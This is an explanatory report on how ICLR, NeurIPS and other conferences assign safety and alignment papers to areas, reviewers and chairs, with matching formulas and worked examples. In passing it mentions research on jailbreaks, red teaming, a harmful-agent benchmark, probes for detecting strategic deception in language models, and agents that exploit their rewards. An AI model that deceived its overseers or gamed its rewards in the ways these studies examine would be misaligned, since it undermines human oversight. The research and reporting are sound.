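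The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) list safety and ethics as separate submission areas. ACL's *[EMNLP 2025] First Call for Papers* has one area for "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" and another for "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness". *Main Conference*, the call for ACL's own 2026 meeting, lists the same two areas.

However, authors first send their papers to a shared reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, and later commit the reviewed papers to one of these conferences. The service's published list of 30 areas plus special themes includes ethics, bias and fairness, but not safety or alignment. As at ICLR, the submission form may differ from the published list. The calls show that the organizers consider safety a distinct topic, but not that it has its own group of chairs.

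This matters because, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Peer review process participants*, a paper's topic helps direct it to suitable chairs and reviewers, and each area has its own senior area chairs. A safety paper without an area of its own has to go under another one. ACL Rolling Review's *Area Keywords at ARR* (2024) put red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) under language modeling, adversarial attacks under interpretability, and policy and governance under ethics. Papers on these three topics could easily have gone to three different sets of senior area chairs.

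After many requests, ACL Rolling Review added areas for language modeling and human-centered research. It also planned to use the keywords to see which subtopics were growing and decide when one needed its own area. ICLR could sensibly do the same with the results of an audit.

ACL's experience suggests that a conference can manage many more areas than ICLR has. The 2026 meeting had more than 12,148 submissions (ACL (2026)), and its call lists 34 areas, including the special theme. That is about 360 submissions per area, compared with about 940 at ICLR. These are averages, and ACL's figures do not include the number of papers about safety.

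ICLR could also keep its broad area and ask authors for a second label within it. NeurIPS did this with its subareas in 2020, and AAAI's keywords divide its alignment track similarly. Chairs could then group the privacy proofs together, while a paper on both safety and inclusivity would stay under a heading that covers both. The second label would also save an auditor much of the work of sorting papers, if authors chose it carefully.

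## Choosing a primary area for a safety or alignment paper

NeurIPS gives authors detailed advice on choosing a track and a contribution type, but neither conference offers much help with choosing a primary area. Authors have to infer how to choose from the advice on tracks and from the purpose of primary areas, which is to help chairs find suitable reviewers.

### Five steps

1. Read the list of areas on the current form, because the one in the call for papers may differ. NeurIPS (2026) opened its submission sites on April 15, 19 days before abstracts were due, so authors had time to look.
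2. Write down the paper's main contribution in one sentence. In an FAQ on tracks, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to choose by main contribution, even if the paper has others. If a paper presents a better architecture along with some new tests, the architecture decides. When a case is truly ambiguous, authors should consider how they want reviewers to judge the paper, and frame it to match.
3. Ask which experts could tell whether that sentence is true. A paper with "safe" in its title may depend on a proof that only a learning theorist could check.
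4. Look up which areas the authors of the closest recent papers chose. OpenReview shows the area on each ICLR paper's page. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, has a searchable table of accepted ICLR papers with their areas and abstracts. Another dataset on Hugging Face includes NeurIPS papers and records the decisions.
5. Write the abstract and keywords for the same experts. ICLR reviewers bid on abstracts, so the first few sentences should name the subject and the central claim. ICLR lets authors edit the abstract until the paper deadline but rejects papers whose new abstract reads like a different paper. It is therefore best to settle on an area before the abstract deadline.

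NeurIPS's advice about main contributions is for tracks and contribution types. Extending it to areas is an inference, as is choosing by expertise and by precedent. If the two conflict, expertise is the better guide, because precedent only shows what other authors chose, and they could not know whether another area would have served them better.

### Where authors file safety papers

Past submissions are often an inconsistent guide to choosing a primary area. Among the ICLR 2026 submissions, *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* was in the alignment and safety area. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train language models on people's preferences. A benchmark of algorithms for fairness-constrained training was in datasets and benchmarks instead, although the alignment and safety area's heading includes "fairness".

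The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has a separate area for safety, but Peter Chen and colleagues filed their accepted paper *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* under large language models, according to a dataset on Hugging Face, with "AI Safety" as one of its keywords. Two accepted ICML papers about false statements by language models are also in different areas. *REALISTA*, which searches for inputs that trigger such statements, is listed under safety, while *Beyond Reactivity*, which uses statistics to guarantee that answers are factual, is listed under large language models.

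These papers show that an author who looks for precedents only in the safety area will miss some. There are too few of them to show what share of safety research is submitted under other areas.

### The alternatives at ICLR

Five ICLR areas besides alignment and safety are realistic options for safety papers. The reasons in the table are inferences about each area's likely reviewers.

| Area | For | Against |
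|---|---|---|
| Foundation or frontier models | Reviewers know how developers train and test language models | They may treat safety as one more benchmark score |
| Interpretability | Reviewers can judge claims about what a model represents internally | They may not ask whether the finding would help anyone supervise a model |
| Reinforcement learning | Reviewers understand rewards and how agents exploit them | They may expect results on standard control tasks |
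| Datasets and benchmarks | Reviewers pay attention to how authors build and score a test | They may not know whether the attacks in it are realistic |
| Learning theory | Reviewers can check proofs and rarely demand large experiments | They may find the mathematics routine even if its use in alignment is new |

One way to decide is to imagine the paper without its safety motivation. If a reinforcement learning researcher would still want to read it, reinforcement learning is a serious option. If no one would, the paper belongs in the alignment and safety area. That area is so broad that a paper on jailbreaks could go to an area chair who mostly works on privacy, so a specific abstract is especially important.

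### Areas and contribution types at NeurIPS

The NeurIPS 2026 call has no safety heading, so main-track authors have to choose by method or kind of model, unless the form has a more specific entry. "Language and multimodal language models" suits most work on jailbreaks, preference training and deception, but it is crowded, and few of its reviewers specialize in safety. "Decision-making, reinforcement learning, and control" is better for work on agents that exploit their rewards, and "Human interaction in AI systems" for studies of how people supervise models. "Socio-technical aspects of AI" suits work on governance because its reviewers are more likely to accept case studies and legal argument as evidence, but they may be less able to judge a technical defense.

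Main-track authors also choose one of five contribution types. The descriptions in the table follow the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, which explain how to apply the review criteria to each type. The safety examples are hypothetical.

| Type | What reviewers look for | Possible safety paper |
|---|---|---|
| General | Sound claims that others can use or build on | A new defense against jailbreaks |
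| Theory | Correct proofs and reasonable assumptions, with or without experiments | A bound on the data needed to learn people's preferences |
| Use-inspired | A real need outside the NeurIPS community, and comparison with any non-machine-learning methods in common use | A monitoring system designed with a hospital's staff |
| Concept and feasibility | A highly novel idea with strong support, even if one paper can't test its full scope | A new way to supervise models more capable than people |
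| Negative results | A surprising finding that the authors explain | Evidence that a trusted safety test fails |

NeurIPS (2026) expects most papers to be of the general type. It holds concept and feasibility papers and negative results to a high standard of significance and originality. A negative result has to contradict a widely held belief, so an experiment that simply didn't work doesn't qualify. The authors have to analyze the result in depth, but they don't have to offer a remedy.

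Someone who has proved that a safety goal can't be achieved could choose either theory or negative results. NeurIPS's example of a negative result is a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that an algorithm can't satisfy several definitions of fairness at once. Theory is the safer choice unless the result would surprise most specialists, because theory reviewers don't require a theorem to overturn a common belief.

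Authors still need to choose the area carefully after choosing a type, because NeurIPS describes the type as a guide to judging papers and doesn't mention using it to select reviewers. If authors choose theory as the type but an applied subject as the area, their paper may go to reviewers who know not to demand experiments but can't check the proof.

### The other NeurIPS tracks

NeurIPS widened its datasets track in 2026 to cover evaluation as a subject of research (NeurIPS, 2026). The Evaluations and Datasets track now takes audits, red-teaming studies and critiques of existing tests, as well as new benchmarks. Papers don't need to present a new model or beat an earlier result, and accepted ones appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers. Much safety research is about measuring what models do, and this track fits it better than any area of the main track.

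The drawback is the extra requirements. Authors who introduce a new dataset must make it available to reviewers at submission and provide a machine-readable description that includes its limitations and intended uses. If the main contribution is software, such as a benchmark suite, they must also submit working code. NeurIPS may reject a paper without further review if it doesn't comply.

NeurIPS illustrates the boundary between Evaluations and Datasets and the main track with a study that tests language models on legal tasks. The study belongs in Evaluations and Datasets if its main contribution is the test and its findings about the models' reliability, but in the main track, as use-inspired work, if the authors use those findings to build a better legal model. The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak study that ends with a new defense.

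NeurIPS (2026) requires papers in the position paper track to have a central claim that authors can state in fewer than three sentences, and a title that expresses it. Authors can support the claim with experiments, reasoning or a synthesis of the literature, which suits many arguments about AI policy. They must also explain in up to 250 words why the paper belongs in this track, and the chairs may reject it if it clearly fits another one.

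NeurIPS (2026) reports that in 2025 it rejected many position papers without review because they amounted to advertising the authors' own method. Some researchers also felt that the position paper track was biased against technical topics. For 2026, NeurIPS planned to recruit the track's reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks, which should make the track less risky for technical safety arguments.

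### Five papers and where to send them

Suppose a team has proved how many human comparisons a reward model needs to predict people's preferences to a given accuracy. The central claim is a theorem, so the best ICLR area is learning theory. The alignment and safety area would be better if the paper's novelty were a more realistic model of human judgement, which alignment researchers are better placed to assess. At NeurIPS, the team should choose "Theory" as both the area and the contribution type. The closest accepted paper with a known area, by Chen and colleagues, was filed under large language models at ICML. It proposes a training method that doesn't use a reward model, so it is only a loose precedent for a theory paper.

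A benchmark of harmful agent behavior is harder to place. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2025) tests language model agents, which can use outside tools and carry out multi-step tasks. ICLR accepted it in 2025, but its primary area is unconfirmed. Alignment and safety is the better area for such a paper, because weak attacks in a benchmark make models look safer than they are, and reviewers who specialize in misuse are the most likely to notice them. The datasets and benchmarks area would suit a paper whose main contribution is a general method for scoring agents.

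At NeurIPS the same benchmark should go to Evaluations and Datasets, under that track's contribution type for benchmark design. The authors need to plan how to release the harmful tasks. NeurIPS allows restricted access only if it serves the public good and uses an established procedure open to a large section of the public. It also lets authors keep some test items private so that developers can't train on them, but the public part must be the main contribution.

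*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) combines interpretability with a safety goal. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity. The researchers trained probes on two datasets, one with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one with simple role-play, and tested whether they also worked in realistic settings. The paper appeared at ICML, but its submission area there is unconfirmed.

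At ICLR, a paper whose main claim is that probes can catch deception should go to the alignment and safety area, because safety researchers are best placed to judge whether its test scenarios really involve deception. If the main claim were about how models represent truth and falsehood, the interpretability area would be better. At NeurIPS, the most sensible choice for the deception paper is "Language and multimodal language models" with the general type.

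For a differential privacy method, ICLR's alignment and safety area is the obvious choice because its heading includes privacy. *FedSumUp*, a 2026 submission on privacy-preserving federated learning, lists the same primary area. *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment* (Goel, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines privacy with steering, which means changing a model's behavior by adjusting its internal activity. ICLR accepted that paper in 2025, but its primary area is unconfirmed. With a title like that, the abstract should mention the privacy guarantee early, or the paper may attract only alignment researchers who can't check the guarantee.

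The NeurIPS 2026 call has no good area for this kind of paper. "General machine learning" is probably the best choice for a broadly applicable method, and "Language and multimodal language models" for one designed for language models. The contribution type should be general unless the main advance is a new proof.

The last case is a paper arguing that researchers test safety badly, for example by showing that rewording a popular benchmark's grading instructions changes how models rank. At NeurIPS this paper belongs in the Evaluations and Datasets track, which has a contribution type for auditing and stress-testing. NeurIPS places *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, an experimental critique of medical AI tests, in the same track. But it uses a paper on the poor benchmarks of graph learning as an example of a position paper, because that paper mainly aims to offer a broader critique and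 agenda for the field.

An author who is unsure can imagine the paper without its recommendations. If it would still contain a finding about the benchmark, it belongs in Evaluations and Datasets. At ICLR, a paper about a flaw that could affect any test fits best in datasets and benchmarks. If the flaw depends on how models behave when people try to misuse them, alignment and safety is the better area.

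### After the deadline

NeurIPS does not let authors switch tracks or contribution types after submission, and reviewers and chairs can't change the type either. Submitting the same paper to two tracks or types to improve its chances can lead to rejection from both. ICLR accepts no edits between the paper deadline and the release of reviews, "no matter how small". These rules don't specifically mention primary areas, but authors should assume that the area is final too. ICLR allows revisions during the discussion period, but a new area would achieve little then because the reviews are already written.

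The first signs of a poorly chosen area usually appear in the reviews. Reviewers may report low confidence or ask for comparisons with methods that solve a different problem. NeurIPS requires reviewers to summarize each paper in a way its authors would generally agree with, so a summary that omits the main claim is a particularly useful warning. One such review is weak evidence, since even experts sometimes misread papers, and NeurIPS warns area chairs that confidence scores may reflect a reviewer's personality. If most of the reviews have the same problem, the area is a more likely cause, although an unclear abstract could also be responsible.

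At NeurIPS, authors can reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters and include new results. If a reviewer marks down a theory paper for lacking experiments, the authors can cite the reviewer guideline against doing so. NeurIPS also asks area chairs to correct for bias against unfashionable subjects. At ICLR, authors can send the area chair a private comment through OpenReview and revise the paper to clarify its main claim, though reviewers may ignore large changes.

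In either case, the most useful message to an area chair is probably a short one naming the claim nobody has checked and the expertise needed to check it. NeurIPS program chairs can request additional reviews after the authors respond, but authors have no right to them.

Authors can also withdraw the paper and submit it elsewhere under a better heading. But if they withdraw it from ICLR after the submission deadline, it stays on OpenReview and ICLR reveals their names immediately.

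## How the area affects which reviewers and chairs a paper gets

ICLR closed submissions for its 2026 conference on September 24, 2025, and scheduled the assignment of papers to reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs for September 28, according to its guide for senior area chairs. Four days is too short to match so many papers by hand, so software does most of the matching. The program chairs can include a paper's primary area in the score the software gives each possible match, use it to decide which chairs handle the paper, or leave it out. NeurIPS has done each of these in different years. ICLR's guides for chairs don't mention the primary area.

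### Conflicts, affinity scores and bids

The software first rules out anyone with a conflict of interest. Under NeurIPS's 2026 rules, people have a conflict with an author if they shared an institution or coauthored a paper in the past three years, or if one supervised the other's PhD. The rules also exclude family members and close friends. Such rules probably remove a larger share of the experts in a small field, where many specialists have worked together.

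People do not always declare their conflicts of interest. In *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences*, Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues (2022) describe the system they built for AAAI's 2021 conference, which ICML and others later adopted in whole or in part. They searched publication records for past coauthors and likely supervisors, and added at least one undeclared conflict to 79% of submissions.

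Software then estimates how well each remaining person knows the paper's subject. OpenReview's guide *How to Compute Affinity Scores Manually* defines an affinity score as a number between 0 and 1 used to create matches. The usual method compares the text of the submission with the person's publications. The Toronto Paper Matching System, which many conferences used in the 2010s, infers the mix of topics in each text and compares the mixes. Newer systems use a language model to turn each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how close the lists are. The text score doesn't depend on the primary area in either case, so a paper on jailbreaks has the same affinity with a given reviewer whether its authors file it under safety or under foundation models.

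Reviewers and chairs can then bid by looking through titles and abstracts and marking papers as, for example, "eager", "willing", "in a pinch" or "not willing". According to *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), a study of collusion among reviewers, they usually filter the list by subject area first. The area can therefore affect who bids on a paper even if the matching formula doesn't use it. Someone who studies deception in language models may never see a relevant paper filed under reinforcement learning.

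Bids are also scarce. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) reports that half of the reviewers made 90% of the positive bids at NeurIPS 2016, then called NIPS. Most papers needed six reviewers, but 278 of the 2,425 papers had at most two positive bids from reviewers, and 1,090 had none from any AC. For papers like these, the match depends almost entirely on the other information.

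ICLR gave bids a smaller role in 2025 and 2026. Its timetables for those years list only negative bids, due a few days after the first assignment, which let reviewers avoid a paper but not request one. For 2027, ICLR again plans for reviewers to bid but doesn't specify which kinds of bid it will allow.

### How much a declared area can count

Some conferences add a score for how well the subject areas of the paper match those of the reviewer. At NeurIPS 2016, authors, reviewers and ACs all selected the areas most relevant to them, and the organizers computed

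score = b × (s_affinity + s_subject).

Both terms in the brackets ranged from 0 to 1, so a match in declared areas could count for as much as a match in text. The bid set the multiplier b, which ranged from 0.25 to 1. The organizers used this formula for both reviewers and ACs.

The AAAI 2021 organizers based half of the score for matching reviewers to papers on subject areas and the other half on two measures of text similarity, before taking bids into account. They trusted the areas more because authors and reviewers had stated them, whereas software had to infer expertise from text.

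Each author chose one primary area and could add secondary ones, and reviewers did the same. The organizers rated a reviewer's expertise as 1 in their primary area and 0.5 in each secondary area. They estimated expertise in the other areas, for instance from how often two areas appeared together on the same paper or profile. To score a match, they took a weighted average over the paper's areas, giving its primary area a weight of 1, its best-matching secondary area 0.5, the next one 0.25 and so on. The primary area therefore always counted for more than all the secondary areas together.

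Suppose a paper on safe reinforcement learning goes through this system, and a possible reviewer has an expertise of 1 in reinforcement learning and 0.1 in safety. If the authors choose safety as the primary area and reinforcement learning as the only secondary one, the subject score is (0.1 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 = 0.40. If they change only the order of the two areas, it is (1 + 0.5 × 0.1) / 1.5 = 0.70. With both text scores at 0.60, the overall score before bids is 0.50 in the first case and 0.65 in the second.

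A bid could matter more than that. The organizers raised the score to a power that depended on the bid: 20 for "not willing", 1 for no bid, 0.67 for "in a pinch", 0.4 for "willing" and 0.25 for "eager". Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, a power below 1 increases them and a power of 20 shrinks them to almost nothing. An eager bid raises the two scores in the example from 0.50 and 0.65 to 0.84 and 0.90, removing most of the difference between them. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (2026) uses the same powers in its simulations.

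Leyton-Brown and colleagues chose powers so that reviewers could not get papers they were plainly unqualified to review just by bidding on them. This protection is limited, because an eager bid raises a score of 0.05 to 0.47. But a reviewer with such a low score still has to compete with better-qualified reviewers for the paper. The median paper had 1,446 reviewers whose score passed the organizers' minimum of 0.15, though only 43 of them had also bid positively on it.

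The organizers also relied on the subject score when a match scored below 0.15. They had noticed that a low subject score was a better sign of a bad match than a low text score, and they wanted any poor match the system had to make to at least be within the same area.

In 2024, NeurIPS matched reviewers to papers without using subject areas. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024), who ran the matching with the organizers, calculated each match score by adding the affinity score to a number for the reviewer's bid. They later found no statistical difference in the average match score between areas, although some areas were much larger than others. This suggests that small areas can get suitable reviewers without a subject term. But the algorithm maximizes this same score, so the comparison between areas can't be used to detect errors in the affinity scores.

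Xu and colleagues did find differences in workload. Reviewers who specialized in bandits, the study of how to learn by trial which of several options gives the highest reward, got noticeably more papers than most. They concluded that NeurIPS would have to recruit more reviewers for such areas. Organizers can therefore use area labels to see where they are short of experts, even though the formula doesn't include the labels.

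### Matching everyone at once

If software gave each paper its highest-scoring reviewers, a few well-known experts would get hundreds of papers. Conferences instead look for the set of matches with the highest total score that respects everyone's limits. Let sᵢⱼ be the score for paper i and reviewer j, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if reviewer j gets paper i and 0 otherwise. The basic problem is to

maximize Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

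subject to

- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = k for every paper i, so that each paper gets k reviewers
- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ cⱼ for every reviewer j, whose load limit is cⱼ
- xᵢⱼ = 0 wherever reviewer j has a conflict with paper i.

OpenReview's default method assigns papers using linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution under constraints. Conference organizers run the automatic assignment for senior area chairs first, then for area chairs and reviewers, according to OpenReview's *How to do automatic assignments*.

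Because the software optimizes the total score across all papers, each paper's reviewers depend on the other submissions. If many authors submit papers on a topic with few experts, some of those papers will get reviewers who know the topic less well. This effect was modest at AAAI 2021. When the organizers ranked all possible reviewers for each paper by score, the reviewers assigned to a typical paper had an average rank of about 12.

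Organizers can add goals to the formula as bonuses and penalties. AAAI's organizers penalized matches that gave a paper two reviewers who had co-written papers, and rewarded matches that gave it reviewers from different parts of the world. In tests, all the extra goals together lowered the average match score by only about 2%. NeurIPS 2024 added randomness to make it harder for reviewers to get assigned a friend's paper. The new method kept 98% of the default method's total score. When Xu and colleagues drew three assignments from it, more than half of the matches differed, so an author who gets unsuitable reviewers may have been unlucky.

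People correct the assignments afterwards. At AAAI 2021 the chairs made about 4.5% of the final assignments by hand, many of them after reading the first reviews. NeurIPS tells reviewers to inform their AC right away if they don't feel qualified, and expects assignments to change during the first week. The choice of AC matters especially at ICLR, because the AC adds the fourth reviewer and may replace two of the others. An AC who knows the field can spot an unsuitable reviewer and think of a better one.

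### Where the conferences document the area's role

The table shows what each conference has published about subject areas in matching. "Undocumented" means that the organizers' published accounts and guides don't show whether the software used the area.

| Conference | Matching reviewers | Matching area chairs |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2016 | Areas can count as much as text | Same formula |
| AAAI 2021 | Areas make up half the score before bids | Same formula |
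| NeurIPS 2024 | Areas not in the score | Undocumented |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Undocumented | Papers from one area, as far as possible |
| ICLR 2025 | Research profile; area undocumented | Research profile; area undocumented |
| ICLR 2026 | Undocumented | Undocumented |

ICML falls between ICLR and NeurIPS in how much it discloses. It asks its area chairs to indicate their areas of expertise and to bid on papers, but doesn't explain in its instructions for them how it weighs expertise and bids.

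NeurIPS does not specify whether "subject area" in its 2026 documents means the primary area on the submission form. It most likely does, because organizers would otherwise have to classify more than 20,000 papers themselves.

### NeurIPS 2025 turned away from bids

Bids help honest reviewers find papers they understand, but they also help dishonest reviewers collude. In a collusion ring, researchers bid on one another's papers and agree to review them favorably. Some people also create fake reviewer accounts. The NeurIPS 2025 program chairs wrote that they could not assume everyone was acting in good faith, so they relied less on bids and more on OpenReview's matching system. They believed this "likely introduced different types of noise" into the reviews and reported that it gave them more calibration work, but they thought disrupting collusion was worth these drawbacks.

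The chairs did not describe the noise in detail. One likely source is that affinity scores reflect past publications. A researcher who moved from computer vision to AI safety a year ago could once have bid on safety papers, but with text matching alone they will keep getting vision papers until they have published enough on safety. If so, the change would have done the most harm in fast-growing subjects.

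Rules for detecting collusion can also hurt small fields. AAAI 2021 discarded all of a reviewer's bids if at least 40% of the positive ones were for papers by a single author. Leyton-Brown and colleagues acknowledged that a reviewer could innocently bid this way in a small community where few researchers work on the same topic. They accepted some false alarms because most papers had plenty of other qualified reviewers, but that might not be true of a paper on a narrow safety topic.

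Because reviews were noisier, the chairs' judgement mattered more. When reviewers disagreed with each other or with the AC, NeurIPS's 2025 program chairs often looked for consensus between the AC and the SAC. They accepted some papers because an AC argued for them against the reviewers, and rejected some high-scoring papers because an AC had found a serious problem. NeurIPS had also recruited more ACs through self-nomination that year, so more of them were new to the job. The choice of AC could therefore determine whether a paper was accepted, which gave the next program chairs a good reason to look at how papers are assigned to ACs.

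### The NeurIPS 2026 area chair pilot

In its announcement of the 2026 pilot, NeurIPS calls area chairs the "definers and upholders of standards" and sets out three changes to their role. They write the early meta-reviews, face penalties if they neglect their duties, and work, as far as possible, within a single subject area whose standards they have discussed in advance.

NeurIPS intends the single-area rule to help area chairs judge contributions against similar work. According to its handbook, it groups senior area chairs, as far as possible, with area chairs who share a subject area, and encourages each senior area chair to promote consistent reviewing within "the subfield you oversee". The handbook has no equivalent rule for reviewers, whose bids remain an important input to their assignment.

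NeurIPS also planned live and written discussions before the submission deadline, in which ACs would define the core standards of their subcommunities. For example, ACs for language models might have discussed how many models a team must test before it can claim that a defense works in general. Holding the discussions before the deadline keeps anyone from shaping a standard around a particular submission. However, the announcement does not say that NeurIPS would share the standards with authors, who would have had little time to adapt their papers anyway.

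The early meta-reviews make the AC's expertise more important, because ACs have to separate the reviewers' critical concerns from those that authors can ignore. NeurIPS describes this as effectively making a promise to authors, although an AC may still reject a paper if the response is unconvincing. To do this well, an AC has to know whether a missing comparison would change the conclusion. Suppose a reviewer of a paper on detecting deception asks for results on a standard test of general knowledge. An AC who works on deception can tell the authors to ignore the request, while one from another field may make it a condition of acceptance.

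Area chairs who were also authors could not see the reviews of their own papers until they had completed their meta-reviews, or two days before the end of the response period. NeurIPS reserved the right to reject an area chair's own submissions, or ban them from taking part in future, for serious neglect. It promised that senior area chairs would offer support first, and that its Scientific Integrity Chair and Ethics Board would review each case.

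The 2026 program chairs do not appear to have reported how the pilot went, and NeurIPS's newsletter of November 8, 2026 does not cover it. It is therefore unknown how many ACs received papers from only one area, how many joined the forums, and whether decisions became more consistent. If decisions did become more consistent, it will be hard for NeurIPS to attribute that to the single-area rule, because it introduced early meta-reviews and penalties in the same year.

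The 2026 call has no safety heading, so the single-area rule may have spread safety papers over several groups of area chairs (ACs). Different ACs would then have separately discussed the standards for a jailbreak paper under language models and a study of accident reporting under socio-technical aspects. That may suit both papers, but ACs may have had no forum for discussing standards for safety research as a whole.

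### ICLR's chairs and the 2025 leak

ICLR relies on its chairs' profiles instead. Its *Area Chair Guidelines* for 2025 tell ACs that they will get a batch of papers "based on your research profile". ACs could recommend reviewers for these papers or leave the choice to the software, which also used research profiles. The 2025 and 2026 guides for SACs ask them to keep their OpenReview profiles up to date so that ICLR can assign them relevant ACs.

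Between those two years, the number of ACs per SAC rose from about 10, in ICLR's 2025 guide, to about 15. The SACs' duties hardly changed. The 2025 guidelines required ACs to meet online with the reviewers of every borderline paper, and ICLR expected each AC to have three or four such papers. ICLR did not plan to show ACs the overall distribution of review scores, so ACs depended on their SAC to learn whether they were being unusually strict.

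None of these guides states whether the ACs under one SAC work on the same subject. If profiles determine the groups, an SAC who works on alignment will probably oversee several ACs in that field and others whose work is only similar. That SAC would supervise 50% more ACs than a NeurIPS 2026 SAC and would have to compare papers across subjects more often.

In late November 2025, a leak of identities from OpenReview forced ICLR to reassign every paper to a new AC. ICLR learned of the flaw on the morning of November 27 and had finished the reassignment by late the following evening (ICLR, 2025). People had already collected details of more than 10,000 papers, and some were offering reviewers bribes or threatening them. ICLR changed the ACs so that nobody would know whom to pressure, but kept the reviewers because starting again with new ones would have created too much work.

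The new ACs had to judge papers whose reviewers they had not helped choose. ICLR gave them until January 6 to write their meta-reviews and let them ask for emergency ACs to share the work. It also put ACs into groups of three to consult on difficult cases. It has not said whether it used primary areas to find the new ACs or to form these groups.

ICLR later found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but it doesn't rule out that some subjects got less suitable area chairs, because differences between areas could cancel out in the total.

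### Two papers and two chairs

An invented example shows how a single-area rule can work against a paper. Papers P1 and P2 are both about safety, but P1 lists safety as its primary area and P2 lists reinforcement learning. Each area has one chair, who can take one paper. The table gives the affinity scores between the chairs and the papers.

| Chair | P1, filed under safety | P2, filed under reinforcement learning |
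|---|---|---|
| Safety chair | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning chair | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If the software ignores areas, it gives P2 to the safety chair and P1 to the reinforcement learning chair, for a total affinity of 0.75 + 0.70 = 1.45. Under a strict single-area rule, P1 goes to the safety chair and P2 to the reinforcement learning chair, for a total of 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10. The rule lowers the total by 0.35, or about 24%. P1's affinity with its chair rises from 0.70 to 0.80, but P2's falls from 0.75 to 0.30, leaving P2 with a chair whose work barely resembles it.

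Organizers can relax the rule by adding a bonus w to the score of every match within an area. The single-area assignment then scores 1.10 + 2w and the other still scores 1.45, so the software chooses the single-area assignment only if w is more than 0.175. A bonus of 0.10 would keep papers within their areas in close cases but still send P2 to the safety chair. NeurIPS promises single-area assignment only "as far as possible", which would be consistent with such a bonus, but it has not published how it applies the rule.

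If P2 had also listed safety as its primary area, both papers would compete for the only safety chair, and one would have to go to a chair outside its area. The software would move P1, because the reinforcement learning chair can handle it reasonably well. P1 would then have a less suitable chair because of the area chosen for P2. At a real conference with dozens of chairs per area, the effect on any one paper would usually be tiny, but it could add up if many papers moved into the same area at once.

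The example assumes that affinity scores measure expertise accurately, and they don't always. The reinforcement learning chair may score 0.30 because P2 is full of safety vocabulary, and still be the better judge of its algorithm. In AAAI's experience, low text scores are not very informative, which supports this reading. If P2 was submitted to its area because its main contribution is an algorithm, the strict rule may even have led to the right chair.

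### Expertise against narrow standards

The best argument for single-area chairs is that they can compare similar papers. An AC whose papers are all on language models can tell which experiments are routine and which took effort, but an AC with papers from six subjects has to trust the reviewers on most of them. SACs benefit even more, because they have to check that their ACs are equally strict. If one AC recommends accepting 40% of their papers and another 15%, a shared subject makes it easier to see whether the papers or the ACs account for the difference.

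The benefit of this for safety research depends on the area. ICLR's alignment and safety area is so varied that the rule would make a chair's papers look more alike than they are, unless a second label divided the area.

A small group of chairs may settle on a narrow idea of good work. An area with 1% of NeurIPS's 2025 submissions would have had about 216 papers. At that year's average load of 13 papers per AC, it would have needed 17 ACs and, with ten ACs to a group, two SACs. If most of these ACs train models on preferences, they might expect higher benchmark scores from every paper and undervalue a careful study of one troubling behavior. An area with 5% of submissions would need more than 80 ACs, who would be less likely to agree on a single approach.

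Reviewers in one subject have become isolated before. Shah and colleagues drew a network of the reviewers at NeurIPS 2015, linking any two who had reviewed the same paper. One group had few links to everyone else, and most of its members worked on reinforcement learning. It included 50 of the 78 reviewers who had named that subject as their primary area. The researchers warned that such isolation can add noise or bias to decisions, because the group has little chance to learn how others judge papers. They did not show that this happened in 2015, and they found no such group in 2016.

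That case concerned reviewers, whereas the 2026 rule covers only chairs. Reviewers from other fields can still object if the methods popular in an area are unconvincing. But they have limited influence if NeurIPS settles disagreements as it did in 2025, by looking for consensus between the AC and the SAC. When both come from the same area, they are more likely to overlook the same problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the decision is right.

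Limiting each chair to one area also makes it easier to guess who will handle a paper. Someone who wants to influence a decision has fewer people to approach in an area with 17 ACs than in a conference with more than 1,600. A strict area rule for chairs therefore works against the aim of AAAI's diversity bonuses and the randomness at NeurIPS 2024, which were meant to make reviewers harder to predict.

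For large areas, the gain in expertise and consistency probably outweighs these risks. For small ones, it is likely better to give a modest bonus to matches within the area and include at least one AC from a neighboring field in each SAC's group. Organizers could also follow the advice of Shah and colleagues and check the whole network for isolated groups before reviewing starts.

NeurIPS could test the rule directly, since its program chairs already run randomized experiments on the review process every year. They could give a random sample of papers a second area chair (AC) from outside the area and have both ACs write recommendations without seeing each other's. They would need to do the same with pairs of ACs from within the area, because specialists in the same area often disagree about a paper too. If outside ACs disagreed with inside ones much more often than inside ACs disagreed with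 each other, the program chairs could read the papers they disagreed on to see whether the outside ACs had misunderstood the work or noticed something the specialists had missed.

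## Whether the area changes a paper's chance of acceptance

The primary area can affect who bids on a paper and which chair handles it, so it may also affect the decision. No published study appears to have measured this effect. Researchers have instead compared ICLR's acceptance rates across subjects, and the results depend on which papers they count.

### Which papers to count

ICLR 2026 accepted 5,340 of 19,814 submissions, or 27.0%, according to Paper Copilot. Authors withdrew 5,134 papers, and ICLR desk-rejected 907, mostly for breaking its rules. Counting only acceptances and ordinary rejections, which total 13,758, the acceptance rate was 38.8%. The table gives both rates for three years, calculated from Paper Copilot's counts.

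| ICLR | Submissions | Accepted | Share of all submissions | Share of accepted and rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7,304 | 2,260 | 30.9% | 39.7% |
| 2025 | 11,672 | 3,703 | 31.7% | 43.0% |
| 2026 | 19,814 | 5,340 | 27.0% | 38.8% |

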